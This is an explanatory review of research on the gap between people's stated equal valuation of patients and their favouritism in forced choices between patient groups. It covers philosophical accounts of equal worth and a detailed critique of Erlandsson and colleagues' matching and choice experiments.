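# Stated impartiality and revealed favouritism in medical helping choices

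## What it means to value patients equally

A helping dilemma is a choice in which the person deciding cannot help everyone in need. Suppose a health service can fund only one of two programmes, one for 100 women and the other for 100 men. All 200 patients have the same disease and would have the same chance of survival if treated. Many people say the two programmes are equally good because every patient counts the same. If they must pick one, most pick the women. Similar patterns appear when the choice is between children and adults, between patients who are not blamed for their illness and patients who are, and between compatriots and foreigners. Dickert and colleagues (2012) write in *Valuations of human lives* that people value lives unequally despite endorsing egalitarian norms.

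Psychologists and health economists use surveys to measure the gap between the impartiality people state and the favouritism their choices reveal, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can justify the preferences behind it. Both the measurement and the dispute depend on what people commit themselves to when they say that everyone counts equally. This claim has at least four meanings, and a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

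### Four meanings of "everyone counts equally"

In the most abstract sense, valuing patients equally means recognising their equal moral worth, so that no person's life or interests matter more in themselves than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Equality* (2001) describes this idea as widely accepted but too abstract to settle who should get what. Philosophers who agree on it defend competing accounts of what it requires.

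Equal consideration of interests means giving a benefit or harm of a given size the same weight, whoever receives it. The economist Alan Williams, a leading advocate of the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), held this view. The QALY is a measure that counts a year of healthy life as one and a year in poor health as less. Williams (1987) wrote in *Brief response* that a given improvement in health has equal value no matter who gets it, and that a service should provide it unless that prevents a greater improvement for someone else. A patient who would gain more therefore comes first.

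Equal priority for treatment means that everyone who needs treatment to stay alive has the same claim to it, regardless of how much they would gain. The philosopher John Harris, whom Williams was answering, took a position of this kind. Harris (1987) argued in *QALYfying the value of life* that choosing between patients by life expectancy or quality of life is as unwarranted as choosing by race or gender. When a disaster makes it impossible to save everyone, Harris would save as many people as possible, because each life counts equally.

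Valuing patients equally can also mean giving each of them the same chance of treatment. The philosopher John Taurek imagined a rescuer who can save either one person or five, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Impartiality* (2002) retells with a lifeguard. Most people would save the five. Taurek thought the rescuer should toss a coin, which gives each of the six a 50 per cent chance, because going straight to the five leaves the one with no chance.

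These views barely differ in the case of the 100 women and 100 men. The benefits, claims and numbers are equal, and only someone who believes in equal chances would insist on tossing the coin. The views conflict in triage, the sorting of patients when there is too little treatment for everyone. For example, two patients may need the same ventilator. Each has a 10 per cent chance of survival without it. With it, one patient's chance would rise to 80 per cent and the other's to 20 per cent. A doctor who gives the ventilator to the patient with more to gain gives the two neither equal priority nor an equal chance of getting it.

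A doctor who gives the only ventilator to the patient with more to gain does not necessarily think that patient's life is worth more. If the doctor would choose the other patient were their prognoses swapped, the decision depends on what the ventilator can do for each of them, and the doctor can consistently hold that the two are equal in worth. Choosing this way also saves more people. Across 100 such pairs, with one ventilator per pair, about 90 of the 200 patients would survive, compared with about 60 if a coin toss decided each case.

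Medical "crisis standards of care" favour the greatest total benefit in a public emergency, while ordinary standards put relatively more weight on the worst-off, as Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) describe in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*. The rule for ranking patients' claims changes when an emergency begins, but the patients' worth stays the same.

Length of life is more contentious than the chance of survival. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell imagines a drug that can save either Alice, who would then live another 20 years, or both Brian and Cody, who would live another five years each. Chappell (2015) argues in *Against “Saving Lives”* that equal consideration of interests favours Alice, because she stands to lose more than the other two together. Harris's principle favours Brian and Cody, while Taurek's reasoning again leads to tossing a coin. All three philosophers claim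 that their approach shows everyone equal respect.

Chappell argues that Harris confuses the worth of a person with the worth, to that person, of some extra years. Both rely on an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which a parent has one dose of a drug and two children, one dying of a disease and the other only made uncomfortable by it. Tossing a coin for the dose would not show the children equal concern. Chappell argues that if the size of the harm matters there, it should also matter when one early death takes away 20 years and another takes away five. For Harris, the value of a life is above all its value to the person living it. He argues that if several people each want to live as long as they can, ranking them by the years they would gain gives no value to the lives of those who lose. They disagree about whether everyone who wants to live has the same stake in living,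 or whether that stake grows with the years they could still live.

The dispute is harder to follow because writers use "equal worth" and "equal value" differently. Erik Nord, a Norwegian health economist, defined equal worth partly by society's willingness to do "equally much" to protect two people's lives. Chappell rejects this definition because it builds in equal priority. A rejoinder to Harris, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, treats the idea that not all lives are of equal value as implicit in the QALY approach, but still defends the approach. Chappell would keep the equal value of persons and say only that some extensions of life are longer or better than others.

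A survey respondent who agrees that all patients are equal may have any of these meanings in mind, and a later choice contradicts the statement only under some of them.

### Impartiality and relevant differences

Impartiality is deciding between people without giving weight to differences that are morally irrelevant to the decision. The philosopher Bernard Gert analysed a thinner, purely formal notion, on which a person is impartial in a certain respect, towards a certain group, if and only if what they do in that respect is not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. A claim that someone is impartial must therefore specify towards whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She may be impartial between the applicants, whom she judges by merit, and impartial between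 her children, regardless of merit, while still giving her own children more care than anyone else's.

Formal impartiality has no moral content of its own. A murderer who picks victims because they look like a celebrity may be impartial about their religion. A parent who promises an heirloom to one of two sons and then tosses a coin for it is impartial between them, but wrongs the son who was promised it.

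Moral definitions therefore add a standard. For John Stuart Mill, impartiality as a duty of justice meant being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case in hand. *Impartiality* (Cullity, 2013) initially describes deliberation as impartial when the deliberator's own interests, preferences or loyalties do not "unduly" influence it. The encyclopedia article *Equality, Moral and Social* interprets Aristotle's rule to treat like cases alike as a ban on distinguishing between people who are equal in every respect relevant to the treatment in question, even if they differ in other respects. Each formula contains a word that someone still has to interpret ("ought", "unduly" or "relevant"), so two people can accept the same formula and disagree about how it applies to any given patient.

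Favouritism, a systematic tendency to pick one kind of patient over another, is contrary to impartiality only if the difference between the patients is irrelevant. A transplant surgeon with a kidney from a donor of blood group A will regularly pass over patients of group O. This is compatible with impartiality because blood group affects whether the patient's body will reject the organ. Passing over patients just as regularly because of their religion would be partiality. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Harris pointed out that if women do better than men after some operation, a service that maximises QALYs may systematically prefer women, even though nobody in it has given any weight to sex as such.

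William Godwin's example of 1793 shows how widely people can differ over what is relevant. A fire threatens Archbishop Fénelon and a chambermaid, and a rescuer can save only one. Godwin would save the archbishop, whose writings will benefit thousands, even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's mother. He considered this impartial justice because it counts the interests of everyone affected, including future readers. Harris thinks that preferring people for their usefulness amounts to regarding them as more valuable. Many others would object instead to the idea that it makes no difference whose mother she is.

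The same question arises for sex, age, blame and nationality. In the opening case, the disease and the chance of survival are stipulated to be identical, so anyone who defends choosing the women has to point to some other difference. Age is less clear-cut, because a child usually has more years to gain from a cure than an adult, which Chappell considers relevant and Harris does not. The psychology review *Beneficiary effects in prosocial decision making* (2023) uses a related term, "justifiability", for whether people perceive an attribute as morally relevant. A survey can measure that perception but not whether it is correct.

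### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. A review published by Ofwat (2023), the water regulator for England and Wales, describes stated preference methods as surveys that present people with hypothetical scenarios, for use where a good has no market price. A commuter who regularly pays extra for a faster train gives evidence of a revealed preference for saving time. The idea of revealed preference goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to free economics from unobservable quantities such as utility and to work only from observed choices.

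*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) sets out the standard objection that nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. If Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado, an observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict Sam's later choices badly. Similarly, someone who picks a programme for women over one for men may assume that more of the women have small children at home, and would pick the men's programme on the opposite assumption. That person prefers the women's programme, but the choice alone does not show a preference for women.

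Much of the research on unequal valuations uses person trade-off questions. Donald Patrick and colleagues introduced them in 1973 as the "equivalence of numbers" technique, and Nord later gave them their present name. The researcher describes two programmes that help different patients and asks how many patients of one kind it would take to equal a given number of the other. When respondents fill in the number themselves, the question is a matching task. In the opening case, the researcher might ask how many men one programme must treat to be as good as another that treats 100 women. An answer of 100 expresses no preference, 150 favours women and 80 favours men.

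If the value of a programme rises in proportion to the number of people it treats, an answer of 150 means that treating one woman is worth as much as treating one and a half men. There is reason to doubt that value rises this way, since Dickert and colleagues argue that each further life can add less value than the one before. If value rose with the square root of the number treated, the same answer would put the ratio at about 1.22 instead of 1.5. An answer of 100 means equal value however value rises with the number treated, as long as it rises the same way for both groups.

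In a forced choice, the respondent must pick one of the two programmes and cannot answer that they are equal. In the economists' sense, both the forced choice and the matching answer are almost always stated preferences, because nearly all the choices between patients in this field are survey answers about imaginary people, and nobody gains or loses treatment because of them. The exceptions are some experiments with real donations. The contrast between stated impartiality and revealed favouritism uses the terms more loosely, treating the matching answer as the stated preference and the forced choice as the revealed one.

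Answers to hypothetical questions can be very inaccurate. Catalog of Bias, a reference work on research errors, cites a 2009 study by Ozdemir and colleagues on what people would pay for a rheumatoid arthritis treatment with a four-week onset. The figure was $255 in the ordinary survey and $35 among respondents who had first read a "cheap talk" script, a text warning them about the bias in hypothetical answers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) briefly reviews research on humans, including one study in which answers to moral dilemmas like the trolley problem did not predict decisions in real ones, and another in which answers differed more from behaviour when people had less context. Written helping dilemmas offer very little context, often just a disease, a number and one fact about the patients, so it is hard to guess from the answers whether a hospital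 official with real patients would show more or less favouritism than a survey respondent.

Three questions remain. The first is how large the gap is between the numbers people write down and the choices they make, and whether it persists when researchers change the way they ask. The second is what the gap shows about people's values. Someone who writes 100 and then picks the women may only be breaking a tie, which is compatible with believing in equal worth, or may value women's lives more than the number indicates. The third is which human judgements, and whose, a system should follow when its designers build it to act on them. Researchers have aggregated people's preferences about kidney allocation for use in automated systems, but *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that the individual responses were diverse and unstable. Even a designer who wanted only to copy people's preferences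 would have to decide which of their answers to copy.

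## Experiments in which people equate patients and then choose between them

Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020), in *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and force choice*, compared what people wrote down with what they chose for the same patients. In two studies, one in Sweden and one in the United States, participants first did a matching task, in which they made pairs of medical projects equally attractive, and later had to pick one project from each pair. Of the people who had counted both kinds of patient equally, more than four in five then picked the women, the children, the patients not blamed for their illness and the compatriots.

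### How the matching task works

Participants imagined a job in which they divided resources between projects for treating ill patients. Each dilemma showed two projects side by side and listed, for each one, who had the disease, the project's cost and location, how many people needed treatment, a patient's chance of survival with and without treatment, and how many patients the project would treat. In most of the Swedish study's dilemmas, each project cost 400,000 kronor, and about 1,000 people needed a treatment that would raise their chance of survival from 30 to 70 per cent. The two projects differed in one respect, shaded orange, and participants filled in one blank, shaded green.

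In the sex dilemma, one project treated women and the other treated men, while in the age dilemma, one treated adults and the other "children and teenagers". The nationality dilemma compared Swedes with Canadians in the Swedish study and Americans with Germans in the American one. The innocence dilemma changed more between the studies. Swedish participants compared adults in general with adults who mostly ate unhealthily, smoked and drank to excess, and read in a bracketed note that lifestyle choices mattered in the second case. The contrast is sharper in the American questionnaire, reproduced in *Online supplementary material 2 (OSM 2)*, where the healthier group consists mostly of people who exercise regularly and eat nutritious food. American participants were not told that anyone's habits had caused their illness, so they had to infer the blame themselves.

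The researchers defined "exactly equally attractive" to mean that the participant would not mind which of the two projects went ahead. The American participants also worked through a tutorial. In its example, one project raised the chance of survival of 100 patients from 30 to 90 per cent, and the other raised the chance of a blank number of patients from 30 to 70 per cent. Participants read that someone who writes 150 in the blank finds the two projects equally attractive, because each would then save an average of 60 people who would otherwise have died. They were told to write 0 if they would prefer one project whatever the number in the blank, and 100 if the difference shown in orange did not matter to them, so they knew how to answer if they thought men and women count the same.

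### The two studies

For Study 1, 13 research assistants who did not know the hypotheses recruited 1,007 people on two Swedish university campuses in early 2017. The participants were 24 years old on average and filled in a paper questionnaire. Half supplied a missing number of patients, and the other half supplied a missing chance of survival. The researchers excluded 67 people who had skipped too many questions, failed an attention check or misunderstood both comprehension checks, which left 940.

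At least a month after the matching task, the researchers emailed a second questionnaire to the 501 people who had agreed to further contact. Each person received a version built from their own earlier answers. In all, 151 people completed the questionnaire, and one failed an attention check.

For Study 2, the researchers recruited 605 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants did both tasks in one session and always filled in numbers of patients. The researchers had preregistered the study, recording their plan and exclusion rules before collecting the data. They removed 121 people who failed an attention check and another 49 who failed too many comprehension checks, leaving 435 for analysis.

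In both studies, the researchers told participants that they could choose at random if they found two projects equally attractive. They suggested a coin, a die or an online number generator in Study 1 and supplied a number generator in Study 2. In the Swedish questionnaire, translated in *Online supplementary material 1 (OSM 1)*, participants "may" choose at random if they want to, and in the American version they "can" use the generator. An indifferent participant could therefore follow the instructions and still pick a project in some other way.

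### One answer worked through

Suppose a participant sees one project that treats 100 children and another that treats adults, with the number of adults left blank, and writes 130. The participant is saying that treating 130 adults is exactly as good as treating 100 children.

In the choice task, the same person sees those two projects again, now with 130 filled in. Treatment raises each patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, so the adults' project would save 52 extra lives on average and the children's project 40. Choosing the children therefore means saving 12 fewer lives. The participant already took this difference into account when judging the two projects equally good with 130 adults, so they have no remaining reason to prefer either one.

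A single choice proves little, because someone who is indifferent between two projects still has to pick one. But if many people equate two projects and are truly indifferent, about half should pick each one. In Study 1, 74 people who went on to the choice task had valued children more than adults when matching. If they had been indifferent, about 37 would have chosen the children, but 54 did.

The calculation differs slightly for the Swedish participants who filled in a chance of survival. For them, the answer equivalent to 130 adults is an 82 per cent chance of survival for 100 treated adults, which again saves 52 extra lives. They later choose between treating 100 adults and treating 100 children, with a lower chance of survival for the children. "Saving fewer" in Study 1 can therefore mean treating fewer patients or treating the same number less successfully.

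If participants write 100, they later choose between 100 adults and 100 children. If they are indifferent, their choices should again split evenly, but here choosing the children does not reduce the number of lives saved.

### What people wrote and what they chose

The table gives the results for the four differences between patients. The favoured groups are women, children, patients not blamed for their illness, and compatriots. In Study 1, the matching figures come from the 940 people who remained after exclusions, and the choice figures come from the 150 who also did the choice task.

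| Difference | Study | Matched the two groups equally | Equal matchers who then chose the favoured group | People who had valued the favoured group more and still chose to save fewer of its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 1 | 88.3% | 84.4% (114 of 135) | 70.0% (7 of 10) |
| Sex | 2 | 94.9% | 82.4% (337 of 409) | 60.0% (9 of 15) |
| Age | 1 | 31.4% | 81.6% (40 of 49) | 73.0% (54 of 74) |
| Age | 2 | 56.8% | 88.0% (212 of 241) | 82.8% (96 of 116) |
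| Innocence | 1 | 29.9% | 89.1% (41 of 46) | 69.5% (41 of 59) |
| Innocence | 2 | 46.2% | 83.3% (160 of 192) | 73.5% (97 of 132) |
| Nationality | 1 | 75.8% | 93.5% (101 of 108) | 76.5% (26 of 34) |
| Nationality | 2 | 81.4% | 89.7% (313 of 349) | 73.1% (38 of 52) |

The gap between stated and revealed preferences is widest for sex. Almost everyone wrote that women and men count the same, and the few who did not were divided about which sex should count for more. Yet more than four in five of those who valued the sexes equally chose to help the women, and female participants did so more often than male participants. Nationality follows a similar pattern, although more people stated a preference when matching. Among the Swedes, 17.4 per cent valued Swedish patients more, and 6.8 per cent valued Canadians more.

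For age and innocence, much of the favouritism was already visible in the numbers people wrote to equate the two groups. In Study 1, 44.0 per cent valued children more than adults, and 39.1 per cent valued adults in general more than those who smoked and drank. When these people then had to choose between the options they had equated, about three in four chose the favoured group, although this meant saving fewer lives. Erlandsson and colleagues attribute this to the prominence effect, the tendency to give extra weight to the more important or more easily justified attribute when choosing.

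Chance is a poor explanation for most of these results. Among equal matchers, the weakest result is for age in Study 1, where the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 68 to 91 per cent, still well above an even split. Among people who had valued the favoured group more, choices differ statistically significantly from an even split for age, innocence and nationality in both studies.

The result for sex is not significant in either study, because so few people had valued women more. The confidence intervals run from 35 to 93 per cent for the 10 people in Study 1 and from 32 to 84 per cent for the 15 in Study 2. The figure of 15 comes from the article's text, but its table of counts lists 14, which fits the total for the sex dilemma and would make the share 64 per cent instead of 60. The article's summary includes women among the groups that people favour even when it means saving fewer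 patients, but for women that claim rests on the choices of 16 people. The evidence that people favour women when the numbers are equal is much stronger.

The method does not always produce lopsided choices. In another Study 1 dilemma, participants imagined that they had worked for a company whose preservative raised the risk of one of the two diseases. Of the 46 people who had valued patients with that disease more, only 18 went on to help fewer of them. One dilemma in Study 2 compared patients who would certainly die without treatment with patients who had a 30 per cent chance of surviving without it. Treatment raised the chance of survival by 40 percentage points in both groups. The 62 people who had matched these groups equally split almost evenly, 32 to 30.

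### Misread questions and default answers

The matching task is harder than it looks because participants have to cancel out their preference instead of expressing it. A person who cares more about children must write a larger number for the adults. Someone could easily reason that an adult matters 75 per cent as much as a child and write 75 adults next to 100 children. The researchers would count that answer as a preference for adults.

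The later choices suggest that this happened often. In Study 1, 24.7 per cent of participants gave answers that put adults ahead of children, and in Study 2, 15.8 per cent did. All 25 of these people who took part in the Swedish choice task then picked the children, as did 66 of the 67 Americans. Across the four dilemmas and both studies, people chose the favoured group in 270 of the 275 cases in which they had earlier valued the other group more. Some may have changed their minds, but misreading is the more likely explanation. A person who had written 75 adults by mistake faced a choice between 75 adults and 100 children, and anyone who cared more about children would prefer the children's project both for whom it helped and for how many.

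Misreading the matching question makes participants look more impartial than they were. If every answer that put adults first in Study 1 was a slip, 68.7 per cent of participants valued children more, not 44.0 per cent. Misreading also inflates the share of all participants who chose the favoured group, because those who had misread the question got an easy choice. Erlandsson and colleagues therefore analysed the equal matchers, and the people who had valued the favoured group more, separately from everyone else. Slips in the opposite direction cannot explain the results for these people, because someone who cared more about adults and wrote 130 by mistake would later choose between 130 adults and 100 children, and have two reasons to pick the adults.

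A participant might also write 100 out of laziness, because they were reluctant to weigh one group against another, or because the question was too hard. The comprehension checks give a rough idea of how common this was. When one project was clearly more effective than the other, 9.2 per cent of participants in Study 1 and 8.6 per cent in Study 2 treated the two as equal. When the projects differed only in cost, the figures were 14.0 and 26.2 per cent, although some of these people may have sincerely thought that money should not count. *Online supplementary material 3 (OSM 3)* reports that Americans who gave equal answers more often also wrote zero more often (a correlation of 0.37), which suggests that some people used both answers to avoid trade-offs. The median American participant finished the tutorial and all 24 dilemmas in 716 seconds, or about half a minute per dilemma.

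Default answers at these rates could account for only a small part of the 88.3 and 94.9 per cent who matched women and men equally, but they matter more for age and innocence. If 9 per cent of the Swedish participants wrote equal answers by default, they would make up almost a third of those who gave equal answers for innocence. Some of them may have cared more about the patients with healthier habits, in which case choosing those patients would not have contradicted their beliefs.

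### Anchoring on the number 100

Whenever participants had to fill in a number of patients, the neighbouring column showed the number 100. People who adjust from a number in front of them tend to stop too early, which psychologists call anchoring. Suppose a participant really thinks that 200 adults are equivalent to 100 children, but starts from 100 and stops at 130. That person still values 100 children more than 130 adults, so choosing the children is consistent with their real view. A person with a milder preference might never move from 100.

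Erlandsson and colleagues accept that anchoring could explain the gap between people's matching answers and their choices. If it does, the matching answers understate favouritism, and the choices are closer to what people value.

Study 1 offers a partial test, because the participants who filled in a chance of survival saw 70 per cent in the neighbouring column instead of a different number of patients. They matched women and men equally about as often as the others did. The rates were 86.3 and 92.0 per cent in the two versions of their questionnaire, and 88.7 and 86.2 per cent for those who filled in patient numbers. The high rate of equal matching does not depend on the number 100, but it may still depend on having some number to copy, since 70 can also serve as an anchor.

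The survival questions also had a ceiling. A participant who filled in the adults' chance of survival could not go above 100 per cent, a gain of 70 points compared with 40 for the children, and so could not report valuing a child at more than 1.75 adults. Anyone who valued a child more highly than that would have had to write too low a number, and would then have had good reason to choose the children.

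Instead of asking for a matching answer, researchers could offer a series of choices in which the number of adults rises, and record the point at which the participant switches from the children to the adults. Erlandsson and colleagues expected the same pattern but had not tested it, and they noted that participants might treat such a series as choosing rather than matching. Researchers could also drop matching altogether. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2023) compared forced choices with judgements of projects seen alone and side by side, in ten later studies with 9,187 participants.

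### Drop-out and exclusions

The Swedish choice results come from 15 per cent of the people who did the matching task. The researchers had hoped for at least 300 people to complete both tasks but got half that number, even after three reminders. Those who came back might differ from those who did not.

The people who came back had given matching answers similar to those of the whole sample. Of those who returned, 90.1 per cent had matched women and men equally, compared with 88.3 per cent of the whole sample, and 72.8 per cent had matched Swedes and Canadians equally, compared with 75.8 per cent. The clearest difference was that 17.3 per cent of them had put adults ahead of children, compared with 24.7 per cent overall. If most answers favouring adults were slips, the people who replied to the email were probably the more careful readers. Nobody knows what the people who did not return would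 have chosen. However, Study 2 required no second visit, and its equal matchers chose the favoured groups about as often.

In Study 2, the researchers excluded 28 per cent of participants, which made the remaining choices somewhat more lopsided. *Online supplementary material 3 (OSM 3)* gives average scores over seven dilemmas on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 is an even split. The average was 0.47 for everyone and 0.56 after the exclusions, which corresponds to choosing the favoured option about 74 and 78 per cent of the time. People who click without reading pull the average towards an even split, so removing them should raise it.

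From each American dilemma, the researchers also excluded people who wrote 0 because no number would make the projects equal. They were few, from 0.9 per cent for sex to 4.4 per cent for innocence, but some of them may have had the strongest preferences.

The different delays in the two studies help to rule out the possibility that the gap arose because people forgot their matching answers or changed their views. The Swedish participants made their choices a month or more after matching, but the Americans made theirs straight after, and the gap was about as large.

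### Fixed order and the identical projects

In Study 1, every participant saw the dilemmas in the same order, with the same project first in each. People often prefer the first of two equally good options. To test whether participants could choose without a preference, the researchers included two projects, U and V, that differed only in the order of their three mild side effects. Project U came first, and 61.0 per cent of the Swedes chose it, significantly more than half.

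In Study 1, a habit of picking the first project would have exaggerated the preference for women, adults in general and Swedes, who also came first, and hidden some of the preference for children, who came second. In Study 2 the researchers varied the order, and the results moved in the expected directions. Among equal matchers, the share choosing the favoured group fell slightly for sex, innocence and nationality, and rose from 81.6 to 88.0 per cent for age. The country, the participants and the innocence dilemma had also changed, so order may not be the whole reason. In any case, order can explain only a few percentage points.

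A difference in country may also explain the 61.0 per cent. In one of the four versions of the questionnaire in *Online supplementary material 1 (OSM 1)*, Project U takes place in Sweden and Project V in Canada. If a quarter of the participants saw this version and nine in ten of them chose Sweden, while everyone else split evenly, Project U would have received 60 per cent of the choices. But the discrepancy may be a typing error in the document. It also appears in the matching version of this question, where 94.8 per cent of the people with that questionnaire treated the two projects as equal, compared with only 73.0 per cent when the dilemma was openly about Swedes and Canadians. Either they never saw the word "Canada" or they did not notice it in an unshaded row.

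In Study 2, half of the participants saw Project U first and half saw Project V first. Overall, 46.9 per cent chose Project U, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Erlandsson and colleagues take this as the even split they had predicted. It shows that a forced choice does not create a preference between projects that are the same, but individuals may not have chosen at random. If everyone had picked the project they saw first, the totals would also have been even.

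### How many people chose at random

The researchers did not record who tossed a coin or used the number generator. The key to the raw data, *Variable interpretation document*, has no entry for it. The counts still allow a rough upper limit on how many people chose at random. If random choosers split evenly, about as many of them end up with the women as with the men. In Study 2, 72 of the 409 equal matchers chose the men. Even if all 72 did so at random, only about 144 people would have chosen that way. The other 265, or 65 per cent, must have picked the women in some other way.

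By the same calculation, the share of equal matchers who left the decision to chance in the other dilemmas was at most 13 per cent (nationality in Study 1) to 37 per cent (age in Study 1). The true figures may be lower, since some people will have chosen men, adults, smokers or foreigners on purpose. So most equal matchers did not leave the decision to chance, although the researchers had suggested it and, in Study 2, gave them a way to do it.

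The equal matchers may only have been breaking a tie, since they chose only between equally effective projects. Nobody who had written 100 had to decide between helping 100 women and 101 men, so the design cannot show whether they would have favoured one group even if that meant helping fewer people.

Participants could give up lives for the favoured group only if they had valued it more when matching. In the Swedish choice task, 36 per cent of all participants gave up lives for the favoured group when patients differed in age, 28 per cent when they differed in innocence, 17 per cent in nationality and 5 per cent in sex. In the American study the figures were 23, 23, 9 and 2 per cent, in the same order. The researchers coded only the direction of each matching answer in these analyses, so someone who gave up one patient counts the same as someone who gave up a thousand.

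## What a forced choice shows: a tie-break, a hidden valuation or a need for a reason

A person who rates saving 100 women and saving 100 men as equally good may still pick the women for several reasons. They may think the patients equal and use sex only to break the tie. They may have valued women more all along, and given equal numbers because unequal ones would look bad. Or they may have no fixed view about women and men, and pick the women because that choice is easier to explain.

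These explanations predict different behaviour. Someone who uses sex only to break ties should switch to the men's project if it saves even one more person. Someone who secretly values women more should sometimes choose the women's project even when it saves fewer people. They should also reveal this preference more readily when nobody can trace their answer, or when the question does not look like a comparison of the sexes. Someone who needs a reason to choose should be influenced by whatever reasons are available. They should show more favouritism when choosing than when rating, and their favouritism should change if they think about their reasons beforehand. The same kind of gap should also appear in choices where nobody has anything to be embarrassed about. More than one explanation can be true, since people differ, and the same person may use sex only to break ties but openly value children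 more.

### Equal and unequal numbers

The obvious test is to make the favoured group smaller. Erlandsson (2021) did this in ten online studies, reported in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*. Some people chose between a medical project for six women and one for six men, and others between four women and six men. Other pairs compared children with adults, Americans with Poles, and relatives with strangers. In the innocence pair, one group was ill despite exercising and eating well, and the other smoked, drank and ate too much. Different people saw each version and nobody did a matching task, so participants had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Anyone who found the projects equally attractive could use a random number generator, and again nobody recorded who did.

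| Favoured group | Other group | Chose the favoured group at equal numbers | Chose the favoured group when it meant helping fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 77.5% (62 of 80), 6 against 6 | 30.7% (23 of 75), 4 against 6 |
| Children and teenagers | Adults | 88.7% (63 of 71), 6 against 6 | 60.3% (41 of 68), 4 against 6 |
| Patients with healthy habits | Patients with unhealthy habits | 81.3% (65 of 80), 6 against 6 | 58.9% (53 of 90), 4 against 6 |
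| Americans | Poles | 85.1% (57 of 67), 6 against 6 | 46.9% (30 of 64), 4 against 6 |
| Relatives | Strangers | 85.7% (60 of 70), 3 against 3 | 70.3% (52 of 74), 1 against 3 |

When the numbers on each side were equal, all five majorities were too large to attribute to chance. At unequal numbers, only two results differed reliably from an even split. Most people chose six men over four women, and most chose one relative over three strangers.

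For women, the reversal is close to what a tie-break would produce. If the two groups of participants were alike, at least 47 of every 100 people (77.5 minus 30.7) would pick the women when there are six of each, but the men when there are four women and six men. Up to 31 in 100 would treat two fewer patients to help women, and some of those choices were probably careless. In two other studies in the series, participants could help either one identified patient or three unidentified ones, and 13 per cent chose the one. Some may have done so deliberately, but the figure is a rough guide to how often people pick the smaller project without much of a reason.

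The results for children and for patients with healthy habits fit the tie-break explanation less well, because about six in ten participants chose the four over the six. Neither result is reliably above half, since fewer than a hundred people saw each pair. The 95 per cent confidence interval for children runs from about 48 to 72 per cent, so people may be evenly divided, or most may be willing to help four children instead of six adults. But people who use a preference only to break ties would choose the larger group every time, whether six adults or six Poles. Even the 47 per cent who chose four Americans are therefore too many for the tie-break explanation.

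The order of the projects may have inflated these figures a little. Erlandsson mentions balancing the order in only one of the ten studies, the one on identified patients, and in the others the favoured group's project was apparently always Project A. If people tend to choose the project they read first, the true percentages are all somewhat lower. That would make the reversal for women stronger and bring the results for children and healthy habits closer to half.

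### Direction without strength

A forced choice shows the direction of a preference but little about its strength. Suppose a person counts one woman as much as *w* men, and value rises in proportion to the number of people helped. They will choose the women whenever *w* times the number of women is greater than the number of men. With six of each, they will choose the women whether *w* is 1.01 or 10. With four women and six men, choosing the men shows that *w* is no more than 1.5, but it could be 1.4 or exactly 1.

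A person who only breaks ties has a *w* of exactly 1 and considers sex only when the numbers are equal. The choice between four and six cannot distinguish this person from someone who values one woman as much as 1.2 men. A choice between 998 women and 1,000 men could, because the first would help the men and the second would help the women. Erlandsson expects numbers like these to change the results, but tested only small groups. So the evidence shows that most people's preference for women is weak, and a pure tie-break is the weakest form it could take.

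The percentage of people who choose a group also does not measure how much each of them cares about it. When the groups were equal in size, 85.7 per cent chose relatives and 85.1 per cent chose compatriots. When choosing them meant helping fewer people, 70.3 per cent still chose the relative but only 46.9 per cent chose the compatriots, even though choosing the relative required a stronger preference. Choosing one relative over three strangers implies giving the relative at least three times the weight of each stranger, while choosing four Americans over six Poles implies giving each American at least 1.5 times the weight of each Pole.

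The percentage shows at least how many people leaned one way on purpose, because random choosers split evenly and cancel out. The counts from Erlandsson and colleagues showed that at least 65 per cent of the American equal matchers must have broken the tie deliberately. The same calculation gives 55 per cent for the later study (twice 77.5, minus 100). These figures would be the same whether these people would have given up no lives for the women or a hundred.

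### Hidden valuations and social approval

Social desirability is people's tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Writing that 130 men are worth 100 women could easily upset someone, while writing the same about adults and children is much less controversial. Erlandsson and colleagues think this is why equal answers were so much more common for sex and nationality than for age, though they call the explanation speculative.

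The same contrast appeared when Erlandsson had people divide a budget between two projects and told them to split it evenly if both deserved it equally. When one project helped six women and the other six men, 63 of 75 people split it evenly. With six Americans and six Poles, 46 of 65 did, and 18 of the other 19 gave more to the Americans. With children and adults, only 24 of 73 did, and 46 of the other 49 gave more to the children. People would answer this way if they hid only the preferences they were ashamed of, or if they sincerely thought that age matters and sex does not.

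People have no reason to hide an unequal valuation if they do not know that a comparison is being made. Other participants in these studies therefore read about only one project, for either six women or six men, and rated it from 0 to 100. The women's project scored 70.2 on average and the men's 70.7, with about 220 people rating each.

This counts against a strong hidden preference for women, but the test is not very sensitive. The children's project scored hardly better than the adults' (69.0 against 67.5), although many people openly favour children when they see both groups. If the test misses a preference that people state openly, it could easily miss one they conceal. Treating six children also scored only 3.6 points more than treating four. Of the five favoured groups, only relatives scored clearly higher, at 72.5 against 63.4 for strangers.

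In the matching experiments, the Swedes had less privacy than the Americans. They had to explain their practice answer to a research assistant in person and later emailed their choices, while the Americans did everything online. If people wrote 100 to please the researcher, the Swedes should have done so more often, but they were slightly less likely than the Americans to match women and men equally. The Swedish equal matchers also chose the women about as often by email as the American equal matchers did online. The comparison is weak evidence, since the countries differed and the American tutorial had explained how to give an equal answer.

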